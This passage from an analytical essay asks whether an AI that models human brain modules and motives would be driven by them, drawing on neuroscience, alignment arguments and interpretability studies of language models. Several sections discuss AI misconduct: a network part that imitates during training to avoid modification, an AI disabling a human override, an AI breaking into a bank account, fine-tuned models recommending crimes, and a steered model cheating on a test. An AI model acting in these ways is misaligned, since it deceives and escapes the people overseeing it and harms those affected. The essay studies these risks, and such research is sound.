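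Laughter is his best-developed example. In babies, an innate rule triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought come before laughter. Years later, a joke can produce such a pattern and make the person laugh, although the steering subsystem contains no concept of a joke.

Parts of this account have experimental support. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, and laughter circuits in tickled rats. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can have many separate teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how close a note came to the song the bird is trying to copy. The same circuits suppress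 these error signals when the bird sings to a mate.

The Thought Assessors are conjecture. Nobody has confirmed that they lie mainly in and around the striatum, that there are hundreds or thousands of them, or that they produce human shame and pride. The essay, whose author is sympathetic to Byrnes and proposed a related theory in 2016, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Byrnes's account fits the objection better than the others because it places basic drives in different structures from most knowledge. An AI could in principle model what a person knows and how she plans without having anything like her hypothalamus. But the account only partly separates drives from knowledge. The Thought Assessors belong to the learning subsystem, so an accurate model of that subsystem would include predictions of what makes her laugh, cry or feel ashamed. Those predictions might or might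 not motivate the AI, depending on how it used them.

The drives also affect what the person learns. Suppose she moves to a new city. A model of her knowledge alone might include the name of the bar where her colleagues meet, but it could not predict whether she would be lonely enough to join them. After a year it would also be wrong about her knowledge, because it would lack everything she learned from the friends she made there. To copy her for long, an AI would have to model her drives too, even if those drives never became its own.

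### Inferring modules from behaviour

Even if the brain has suitable modules, an AI has to find them. Suppose the toy car in *Modularity and Buzzy* has a heat sensor that drives it backwards at speed 2 and a light sensor that drives it forwards at speed 5. Near a hot lamp, it moves forwards at speed 3. An observer who sees only this can't work out each sensor's effect, since 4 forwards and 1 backwards would give the same speed.

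Experiments can help show how the effects of heat and light combine. Heat alone makes the car reverse at 2, and light alone makes it advance at 5. If heat and light together make it advance at 3, the two effects are simply being added. If it advances at 5, the light sensor may be switching the heat sensor off.

After these trials, the observer can predict what the car will do but still doesn't know that it has two modules. A single circuit that multiplied the light by 5, multiplied the heat by 2 and subtracted would behave the same way in every trial. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that a policy alone doesn't reveal the wants behind it. But if a damaged car no longer avoided heat and still drove towards light, the two responses would probably depend on different parts. This is why researchers learn more about modules from patients with brain damage than from healthy people, but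 a record of ordinary behaviour contains few such patients.

Asking people doesn't solve the problem either, because the experiment with the tights suggests that they often can't say which part of their mind produced a choice.

### Training on brain recordings

Recordings of the brain offer a more direct view. In *WBE and DRL*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes using them as extra training data for neural networks. The simplest version uses only eye tracking. In a more ambitious version, a scanner records many people's brains while they look at the same images. The network repeatedly adjusts itself to match each person's activity, in the hope that it will learn the general method all these brains use.

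Gwern suggests that brain scans could push a network to divide into the same modules as human brains. The aim is to imitate brains in general, not a particular person's. If the network did divide this way, engineers might be able to examine its modules one at a time. But a network can match the activity in a brain area without doing the same job in the same way, so engineers would still have to check what each module did.

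The proposal could also work against the objection. Gwern suggests treating brain activity as a reward when people can't easily explain their reactions, such as moral judgements or feelings of safety. This would train an AI to pursue what sets off human reactions, so it might take on something close to human motives. Gwern presents the idea as a neglected long-term possibility, and suspects that for most tasks a simpler method with more data would do better at present.

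*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes modelling the brain without identifying its parts. An emulator is a model trained on simultaneous recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour to predict both. The theory's central conjecture is that behaviour and conscious states depend on which patterns of neural activity occur, not on what caused them. Mitelut infers that a good enough predictive model could become functionally indistinguishable from the animal, perhaps even conscious, without anyone understanding how the brain works.

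The evidence that the brain is modular in this way is indirect. Surgeons can produce emotions, images and a desire to move by stimulating a patient's brain with electricity, so some mental states can have an artificial cause. But the living brain still does the rest of the processing that produces these states, and an emulator would have to do that processing itself.

Mitelut also argues that enough data could feasibly be collected. Recording 128 brain regions in each of 15 rodents for two years, 1,000 times a second, would produce about 120 trillion measurements, comparable to an estimate of the amount of text used to train GPT-4. This comparison overstates how much information the recordings would contain, because measurements a thousandth of a second apart are usually almost identical, whereas successive words in a text are not.

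An emulator would support the broad view's claim about reproduction, but not the modular objection. It models the whole animal at once, so its predictions would include the effects of hunger and fear without showing where either could be separated from the rest.

### What TRIBE v2 predicts

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, is the most ambitious recent model of human brain activity. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity". The model predicts the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by about five seconds.

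d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. Three existing AI models turn a film's images, its sound and a transcript of its speech into lists of numbers. A transformer combines these over a window of 100 seconds. A final layer then converts the result into predicted activity, once per second, at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain and 8,802 points deeper inside. The data cover 720 people and more than 1,000 hours of scanning, but the main training used only 25 of them, each scanned for many hours. The other 695 served to test the model on new people.

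In the test dataset where the model did best, the correlation between its predictions and the group's average response was close to 0.4. This was about twice the correlation obtained by using a typical participant's own scan as the prediction. The gap is partly expected, because one person's scan contains a lot of noise and individual variation that the group average removes. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Further training on up to an hour of a new person's scans improved the model's predictions for that person.

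TRIBE v2 also reproduced the results of classic experiments. It predicted stronger responses to faces, places, bodies and written words in the areas where those experiments had found them, and it identified the core of the language network when given speech and other sounds. D'Ascoli and colleagues divided the model's final layer into five statistical components, which resembled five known brain networks, including those for language and motion. They chose the number of components themselves, so it is not a finding about the brain.

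Independent tests have had mixed results. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) used the model to repeat a study of how people view charts. The model got the direction of 11 out of 14 effects right, mostly in visual areas. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time.

*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) compared a model's predicted brain responses to moving and still dots. Of the 1% of points that responded most to motion, 22% lay in the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the surface. That share fell to 11% when Strawa removed the video's silent soundtrack, which should have made no difference. The model also showed no sign of two maps that real brains have, one of positions in the visual field and one of sound frequencies.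 The absence of the visual map was predictable, because the model averages its visual information over the whole image, but the absence of the sound map still lacks a clear explanation.

The model's accuracy matters less to the objection than what the model leaves out. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer and not as a producer of behaviour. The participants lay in a scanner and watched films or listened to stories, so the data contain almost no evidence of how a brain area influences a choice. The model covers deeper regions including the amygdala and the hippocampus, but not the hypothalamus or the brainstem. If Byrnes is right, its predictions leave out most of the machinery that supplies human drives.

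Other researchers point out that models like TRIBE v2 lack a mechanism. *NeuroWorld* (2026) notes that TRIBE v2 maps stimuli directly to responses, without a brain state that develops over time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) says that such models don't directly explain how the brain's wiring, or its balance of excitation and inhibition, generates the activity they predict.

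Damage to the brain's face area can leave a person unable to recognise her own family, because other parts of the brain depend on what it does. In TRIBE v2, by contrast, the predictions for every area come from the same internal numbers, and the model doesn't use one area's predicted activity to predict another's. An engineer could therefore delete the output for the face area without changing any other prediction.

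## Could an AI model human modules without being controlled by them?

In a person, activity in the amygdala can end in a shout or a slammed door. When TRIBE v2 predicts the same activity, the result is a list of numbers, and nothing happens unless somebody uses them. The modular objection relies on this difference between a part of the brain and a model of that part. It has three premises:

1. Specialised parts of the brain produce human behaviour.
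2. An AI can model those parts well enough to predict what they will make people do.
3. An AI can use such predictions without the predicted urges moving it to act.

If all three are true, an AI could copy human behaviour without human motives controlling it.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, especially for wants and decisions, but the argument could work without it. If the mind doesn't divide neatly into modules, an AI could model the whole person and use that model's predictions in the same way. Defenders of the broad view already accept something close to the second premise, because they think an AI can learn to reproduce what people do. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, and whether it is true depends on how the AI uses its human model.

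### A planner and an imitator

Suppose an AI negotiates by email for a homeowner who is in dispute with a furious builder. The homeowner offers £8,000. If the builder refuses, they go to court, which costs the homeowner £12,000 in all. The AI has a human model, trained on records of many such disputes, that predicts what either side will write next.

A planning AI has its own goal and consults the human model as a forecast. Let m(r | h, a) be the probability that the builder gives reply r after history h and message a, and let U(r) be the value of that reply for the AI's goal. The AI sends the message a with the highest value of

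V(a) = Σ m(r | h, a) U(r)

where the sum covers all the builder's possible replies.

An imitating AI has no such goal, and the human model's output is its action. The model predicts what a person in the homeowner's place would write, and the AI writes each message with that probability:

π(a | h) = m(a | h)

The table gives invented figures for three possible messages.

| Message | Chance that the builder accepts | Average cost to the homeowner | How often people send it |
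|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and offer | 60% | £9,600 | 20% |
| Offer alone | 30% | £10,800 | 30% |
| Insult and offer | 5% | £11,800 | 50% |

If the planning AI's goal is to keep the cost down, it always apologises. The imitating AI insults the builder half the time, as people do, and the homeowner pays £11,060 on average, £1,460 more than with the planning AI.

Both systems model anger. The planning AI treats the builder's anger as a fact that affects the outcome, like the court fees. The anger of past homeowners determines what the imitating AI writes, whether or not anything in the system feels angry.

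We can test whether human modules control an AI by changing its goal and leaving its human model alone. If engineers reversed the sign of U, the planning AI would use the same forecasts to start a quarrel and would insult the builder every time. The imitating AI has no U, so engineers would have to change the human model or the person it imitates to change its behaviour.

The objection concerns an AI that copies people, which this planning AI doesn't do. But suppose engineers give the planning AI the goal of passing for a human over thousands of negotiations. Its best plan would be to insult builders about half the time. Although its messages would look just like the imitating AI's, it would stop copying people as soon as something else served its goal better. A planning AI can therefore satisfy the third premise while behaving exactly as people do.

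### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Such a system is hard to imagine because people who understand a feeling often share it. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky separates the two. He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by making one's own brain behave like it. Brains are too complex for anyone to work out another person's from scratch in a lifetime, but everyone has a similar one to experiment with. "Sympathy" goes further and means smiling when others smile and hurting when they hurt.

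Yudkowsky suggests that sympathy evolved because it required only a small change from empathy. A parent who winces when a child winces will help in many situations without needing a definition of what the child wants. The same tendency helps people keep allies.

But people don't extend sympathy to everyone. As Yudkowsky notes, they can kill enemies without a qualm, while a bystander with no side in the war winces at any dead child. Soldiers planning an ambush may accurately predict what frightened men will do without wanting to spare them. So even in a human brain, predicting a feeling doesn't guarantee the motive that usually comes with it.

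A computer can also keep prediction and feeling more separate than a brain can. Someone who walks into a dark room can't use her visual cortex for hearing until the lights come on, but a computer can easily stop one program and run another. An AI could model the angry builder in a separate program, perhaps one that works quite differently from the rest of the system, and read the result.

Yudkowsky's extreme example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would treat people as machines with levers and learn which levers get it more paperclips. It might display a smile because people are more helpful to things that smile. The example shows that the idea is coherent, but it describes a planning AI, so it assumes the separation between the AI's goal and its model of humans that the objection has to establish. Developers train a language model as one network on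 human text, rather than writing down a goal and attaching a model of humans to it, so any separation has to develop during training.

### The actress and the drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates what training might produce with the example of an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She could learn to do this, and even act out her predictions, without getting drunk.

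Suppose someone keeps adjusting a woman's brain to improve her predictions of other people. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would think less clearly and might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the adjuster would learn not to make that change again. Training should similarly discourage a language model from becoming confused whenever it predicts a confused writer, because a confused model might expect someone writing in English to continue in Chinese.

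The supplement also argues that prediction usually involves considering several possibilities together rather than acting out one. To predict the homeowner's next message, a system has to consider the insult, the apology and the plain offer, whereas a real homeowner makes only one of them. People often predict Alice's anger by letting part of themselves be angry, which works because their brains resemble hers, but a language model begins training without a similar brain to use as a template.

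This is a good argument that a predictor won't turn into the people it predicts, but it is less convincing as an argument that no part of the predictor will come to work like part of a human brain. Even if a network starts without anything like a human brain, having to predict millions of angry messages may lead it to learn an internal process that works much like anger, because that may be the easiest way to predict them.

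According to the supplement, the actress might indeed develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. She stays sober because other parts of her brain remain in control. If she let the drunk-acting parts drive her car, she would crash as often as a drunk driver, even if she felt sober. Much the same may be true of an AI that imitates humans.

The argument applies to admirable motives as well as bad ones. In one example from the supplement, developers train an AI only on kind things that people have written. Its writing might move readers to tears, but according to the supplement the kindness "wouldn't be real". This claim is stronger than the argument supports, since the actress example shows only that learning to predict kind words need not produce kind motives. The supplement's final position is more carefully stated, and is that anyone who thinks the inner "actress" has come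 to resemble her role needs a further argument.

### Predicting emotions on a game show

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a working program that represents human motives without acting on them. The program predicts how people will expect contestants to feel on the British game show *Golden Balls*, where two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of, for example, $100,000. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

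The program first uses a player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected. This method, called inverse planning, works backwards from the choice by assuming that people usually choose what serves their wants. The wants include money, fairness and a good reputation. The program then compares these wants and expectations with the result. Finally, it converts the comparisons into predictions for 20 emotions, using rules learned from human observers' judgements.

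For example, suppose Arthur splits and thinks there is an 80% chance that Bella will split too. He expects $40,000 on average. If she splits, he gets $10,000 more, and if she steals, he gets $40,000 less. Observers expect joy, relief and gratitude when both split, and disappointment, envy and contempt when Bella steals. Money alone could not account for the observers' judgements. Social wants, such as fairness, affected their predictions for nearly every emotion.

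The program can therefore represent Arthur's envy, and the wish for fairness behind it, without any tendency to take revenge on Bella. This is a small but clear example of what the third premise requires. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences emphasises that the program models how observers reason about emotions, not how contestants feel. If an observer misjudged Arthur's feelings and the program predicted that misjudgement, the prediction would count as correct.

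Earlier research that Houlihan and colleagues cite comes closer to real feelings. Researchers gave a classifier people's ratings of 25 features of events in their own lives, such as how much they controlled what happened. The classifier then predicted which of 14 emotions each person reported. It was right for 51% of 6,000 events, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

The game-show program is also an easy case for the objection. Its designers separated the stages by hand, and it takes no actions that its predictions could control. A chatbot, by contrast, uses the same network for its predictions and its behaviour.

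### When there is no separate planner

A system that learned only to imitate may have nothing outside its model of humans that decides how to use the model's forecasts. In that case, the modelled modules control the system. We could still say that the anger belongs to the model and not to the AI, but this distinction makes no difference to the builder if every action comes from the model.

This reply weakens the objection, but it can also be reassuring. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had that control. An AI that took over and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training it to imitate people more accurately pushes it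 away from such behaviour.

Critics worry that some part inside the imitator might take control. One argument is that an imitator must be able to plan, because it has to simulate people making plans, and that this ability might lead it to seek power over humans. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. If the routine works out how a person would manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments, no computers appear until something carries out the plan. The modular objection is the same worry applied to urges.

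An imitating AI does carry out some of the plans it simulates. For example, the messages it sends may carry out a homeowner's plan to win the dispute. But these are human plans, and Cohen and Hutter describe ordinary human planning as a little lazy and fairly good, which is very different from using every available resource to achieve a goal.

Another worry is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a part of the AI that makes these choices might try to control the world so that it could predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only have seen its choices affect the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its effects would be limited to that computation, and it would have no reason to adopt a more complex account in which it could also act on the outside world.

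The most elaborate worry is that a part of the network with its own goal might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter argue that this part's only useful function during training would be to approve the human imitation. A simpler part that always gave approval would work equally well, so further training should tend to gradually remove the part with its own goal. They are less confident about this reply because it depends on the network's design.

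Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction doesn't rule out lesser harms. An AI that faithfully copies human behaviour may insult people, lie and cheat. The conclusion is also about systems trained to be as human-like as possible, and Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained to achieve long-term goals as much more dangerous. It therefore may not apply to a chatbot that developers later train to get results.

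### Learning to plan before learning what people want

The online discussion *just imitate humans* raises a problem about how an imitator becomes accurate. The original post proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer and recording how they respond to images, videos and other files. Developers would train a system to learn the group's policy, then freeze the system and run many fast copies of it. The author hoped these copies might prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

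One commenter expected the system to start with a jumble of rules of thumb and later develop something more like an agent, with values and an ability to plan. The first agent would be only roughly accurate. Further training could make its values more human, but the commenter thought it would more likely improve the agent's reasoning, so that it predicted and mimicked people more accurately while its values stayed strange.

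One reason, according to another commenter, is that a learner can get a rough idea of how people pursue goals by watching them solve a few puzzles, while human values are far more detailed and take far more data to learn. With limited data, imitation training may therefore produce a capable planner with the wrong goals, which nobody chose.

An earlier post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019), gave an example of how the planning itself could go wrong. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or have wants that can be fully satisfied, while the AI learns to plan without these limits. A homeowner who wants to win a dispute with a builder will write some emails and perhaps hire a lawyer. An AI without human limits might break into the builder's bank account. Krueger was very unsure how serious the problem was, and noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

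Whether data correct such a mistake depends on how often the two kinds of planner would act differently in the recorded situations. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe, so Solomonoff's weighting initially gives it about a million times as much weight as the human-like planner. Suppose also that when the two disagree, the human-like planner gives 50% probability to what the person did and the unlimited planner gives 1%. Each such decision multiplies the human-like planner's relative weight by 50, so four are enough to outweigh the initial difference, since 50^4 is 6.25 million.

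Human records probably contain many decisions of this kind. Cohen and Hutter point out that even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper don't take over the world to make sure they get it right. Cohen and Hutter also think it would be strangely complicated for a system to copy human planning in most situations and switch to unlimited planning in a few.

However, a neural network doesn't compare every possible planner at each step. It changes gradually, and it could go through a stage in which it plans well but has the wrong goals. If training on the record keeps correcting it, that stage will pass, unless the system finds a way to resist correction. But the record can't be used to correct it in situations that no person has faced. Another commenter in the discussion warned that people are reasonably harmless when they have little power over others but often change when they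 gain it. Thousands of fast copies working together would have a kind of power that no demonstrator had, so the record couldn't show how people would use it.

### A simple part in charge of a clever one

In a planning AI, the part with the goal does the reasoning and uses the human model as a tool. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes a design that reverses these roles. He starts by observing that someone with a gun to your head could make you work hard at almost anything. Your aim would be to stay alive, but you would spend your effort on whatever the gunman wanted, and you would be just as intelligent as before.

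An AI could contain both the gunman and the victim. The gunman can be a simple checker that measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The rest has to be intelligent and care about its own survival, or about something else the checker controls, but it doesn't have to be human-like. Armstrong also compares this to a company and an employee, with an internal reward in place of a salary.

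In the dispute with the builder, a human-like part of the AI might strongly want to send an insult. If the checker punished every pound spent above £8,000, that part would probably apologise reluctantly, out of a human-like fear of punishment. The system would then be polite in pursuit of a goal that no human has to share. So human-like motives could help drive an AI without determining its final goal.

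The arrangement may not be stable. Armstrong expects a human-like part to soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as employees sometimes do, which would make the checker unnecessary. This supports his argument that a human-level AI could have almost any goal, but it makes the parts harder to keep separate. The part might also find ways to satisfy the checker without doing what the designers intended, since the checker is much simpler than the part. For example, an employee paid for the number of disputes settled could settle them all at the full price.

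### Joining an AI to a brain

An AI could also join human modules as an extra module, instead of modelling them from outside. Some supporters of brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a computer, hope that people could merge with AI in this way and keep its goals in line with their own. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* quotes Tim Urban's account of how Elon Musk, a founder of the interface company Neuralink, explained the idea to him. The AI would be a "tertiary layer" of the mind that felt like part of the person. Just as you say that you are hungry, not that your limbic system is, you would feel that you had solved a problem yourself when the AI solved it.

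That feeling would not show who was making the decisions. Someone with an AI in her head might mistake its decisions for her own, just as the people in the experiment with the tights were sincerely mistaken about why they made their choices.

niplav found no clear explanation of how merging would work and sets out some possibilities. The person could supply the values by rating possible outcomes, while the AI looked for ways to reach the ones she rated highest. This is a planning AI with a human source for U. The person could instead supply some of the thinking, for example by doing the long-term planning while the AI handled short-term decisions. Or she could override the AI's actions, or the AI could draw its actions directly from her brain. An AI that drew all its actions from her brain would be like the imitating AI, with a living brain in place of the human model.

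Each of these arrangements gives the human part some authority, but niplav doubts that it would last. An AI maximising something other than what the person wants has a reason to remove her ability to interfere. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone and 60 if she can override it. It would then gain from disabling the override if doing so lost it fewer than 40 units. As niplav acknowledges, this reasoning assumes an AI that maximises a goal. It doesn't apply to an AI that already wants to leave her in charge, but then she stays in control because of what the AI wants, not because of the merger. A comment on the essay quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who considers the proposal superfluous because it requires a suitable AI to link with in the first place.

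The comparison with the limbic system also has a weakness, because, as niplav points out, the limbic system is not a planner that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. People have no experience of having their brains connected to something that can outthink them. If the interface could send signals into the brain as well as read them, the AI might manipulate the person directly. A read-only interface would avoid that danger, although the AI could still learn a lot about the person's psychology.

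The main problem, according to niplav, is that most proposals only speed up communication. A person with an interface could give an AI the same feedback she could type, but faster. If the interface made her twice as good at supervising an AI, she would lose that advantage once the AI became twice as capable. As the AI improved, its human partner would also slow it down more, and systems without a human partner might outcompete the pair.

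The comment that quotes Shulman also includes a passage by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that offers the strongest support for the idea. They suggest that an artificial extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might leave a person's values roughly as they were if the brain gradually integrated it, but that connecting a brain to very different programs could change those values substantially. On this view, a person would most reliably stay in control when the added module was most like the modules she already had.

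### From behaviour to motives

Even if the modular objection is sound, an AI could still reproduce human behaviour. A planning AI that passes for a homeowner has reproduced a homeowner's behaviour, whatever its goal. The objection would show only that we can't infer that a system wants what people want from the fact that it behaves as they do. Human-like motives could still be present, since something very like them may determine every message an imitating AI writes.

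This uncertainty matters most when a system starts to do better than people. The planning AI saved the homeowner £1,460 per dispute by doing things people don't usually do, and its goal determined what those things were. If that goal had counted only money, the AI might have won the builder over with a false story about a dying relative. The homeowner could not have foreseen this from a long record of human-like emails, because an AI with a different goal could have written the same emails.

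## Do the human traits inside language models steer what the models do?

To continue a text well, a language model has to take account of who is writing it. The next line of an angry letter depends on the writer's anger, and the next line of a fraudster's email on what the fraudster wants. Models therefore learn to represent many human traits, and researchers can locate and alter some of these representations. The actress who learns to predict drunks and stays sober was a thought experiment, but with language models we can test whether a system that represents a trait also acts on it.

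### Finding and changing a trait

As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model, has 48 layers with 5,120 numbers each. Many traits correspond to a direction in this space of numbers. To find the direction, researchers record the activations for text that shows the trait and for similar text that doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

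v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Imagine a network with only two activations. If they average (5, 2) for angry text and (1, 2) for calm text, then v = (4, 0), so only the first number carries information about anger. To see how strongly the network represents anger in a new text, a researcher measures how far the activations lie along v. To change the network's behaviour, she adds a multiple of v to the activations h while the network is writing:

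h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers call this steering.

Measurement alone can't show that a direction affects behaviour. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared trait directions in a small Qwen model with people's descriptions of 256 characters. The two matched better than in any of 10,000 random reshufflings of the traits, but the model might still not use these directions when it writes. Steering can test whether it does, but a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful experimenters also try pushes of the same size in random directions.

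Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the method for character traits. They need only a verbal description of a trait to produce its "persona vector", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress an unwanted change in character after further training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the same work showed that post-training can shift a model's character along these vectors, often in unexpected ways.

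### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can change its character much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance.

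When Betley and colleagues presented the flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce it either. The flawed code was almost the same with and without the course framing, so it can't be the whole cause. The framing changed what the code implied about its author. A programmer who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who shows the same code to students need not be.

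In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and cars. When GPT-4o had been trained on incorrect car maintenance advice and was asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers without giving it any to copy. Some of that model's written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

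To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest of these features responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

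Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from human text, including malicious ones. The training rewarded bad advice about cars. Strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely, but it also makes bad advice about everything else more likely.

The change was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice brought them down to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. So the general misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are at least partly separate.

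### Was the character already there?

Nadaf tested whether the malicious character exists before the harmful training begins. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, first describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then as cautious, so any difference in the model's activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, and the sets of directions obtained from these differences overlapped heavily.

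Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout the harmful training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that, in the one model tested, the representation of a reckless speaker can cause reckless behaviour. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn a bad behaviour without the character that goes with it.

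Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between malicious and educational code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the malicious version and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. This counts against the idea that the implied author explains the effect, at least for a model of this size.

Other researchers have easily produced emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Its models at first appeared to recover after a few good examples, as GPT-4o did. But much of this recovery depended on the length of the answers, and it was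 no longer immediate once the researchers evened out the lengths.

### Emotions

*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a note from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford University, describes similar experiments on emotion by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 stories about different emotions and recorded the pattern of activations that went with each. They then gave it versions of a text that differed in how much of the painkiller Tylenol someone took. The pattern for fear grew stronger as the dose became unsafe, without anyone in the text having to say they were afraid.

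These patterns also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation during a test, the model began to cheat, as a person desperate to pass might. According to the modular objection, an AI can do without this kind of link between representation and behaviour.

Smaller models have similar directions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports measurable effects of emotion steering in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports that strengthening emotion features also improved the recognition of disgust and surprise in text across all seven models tested.

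None of these results shows that a model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model needs the concept of anger to predict what angry people write, so strengthening the concept will change the model's text. To show that an emotion is the model's own, researchers would need to find a state that changes with the model's history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain.

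*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares steering towards emotions with steering towards ordinary topics. Pushing a Llama model towards joy, anger or bread put matching words into 90–100% of its completions. Since this worked for bread as well as for emotions, matching words alone don't show that a model feels an emotion. The researchers also measured how steering changed the model's choice among 11 descriptions of its state. If an injected state informed the choice, the matching description should gain more than the others. For pain, sadness and anger, it did not reliably do so in either Llama or Qwen, so the test did not show that the models could report the specific state injected.

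### One representation for oneself and others

Most of the evidence suggests that language models do not separate their representation of other people's anger from the mechanism behind their own conduct, which weakens the modular objection. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) summarises a further finding by Sofroniew's team that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant, the helpful character that chatbots learn to play.

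The findings for traits are similar. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models represent what a user or assistant says about itself in mostly the same way as they represent what they read about anyone else. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), researchers showed a model a picture of a person and steered the model towards an emotion. This mainly changed its answers about the person in the picture, but also its answers about the assistant and about someone who was not in the picture.

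A model can represent different speakers' anger along the same direction and still keep track of whose anger it is. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) proposes that models may add a constant mark, u, to the activations for their own messages. The same text's measured strength along a direction w would then differ by about w · u between the model's message and the user's.

For example, suppose a model has two activations, the first representing anger and the second authorship. An angry message could be (3, 1) when the model writes it and (3, 0) when the user does. A part of the network that uses only the first number responds to both messages in the same way, while a part that uses both numbers can respond differently. So even if a model marks authorship this way, we still need to find out which of its behaviours depend on the mark.

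Some developers want to make a model's representations of itself and of others more alike. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a training method that runs a model on a sentence about itself and a matching sentence about someone else, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the two sets of activations. The aim is to make deception less likely, presumably because a deceiver has to treat what it knows differently from what it wants the other person to believe. The method can only work if the model starts out representing itself and others differently.

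### A direct test with pain

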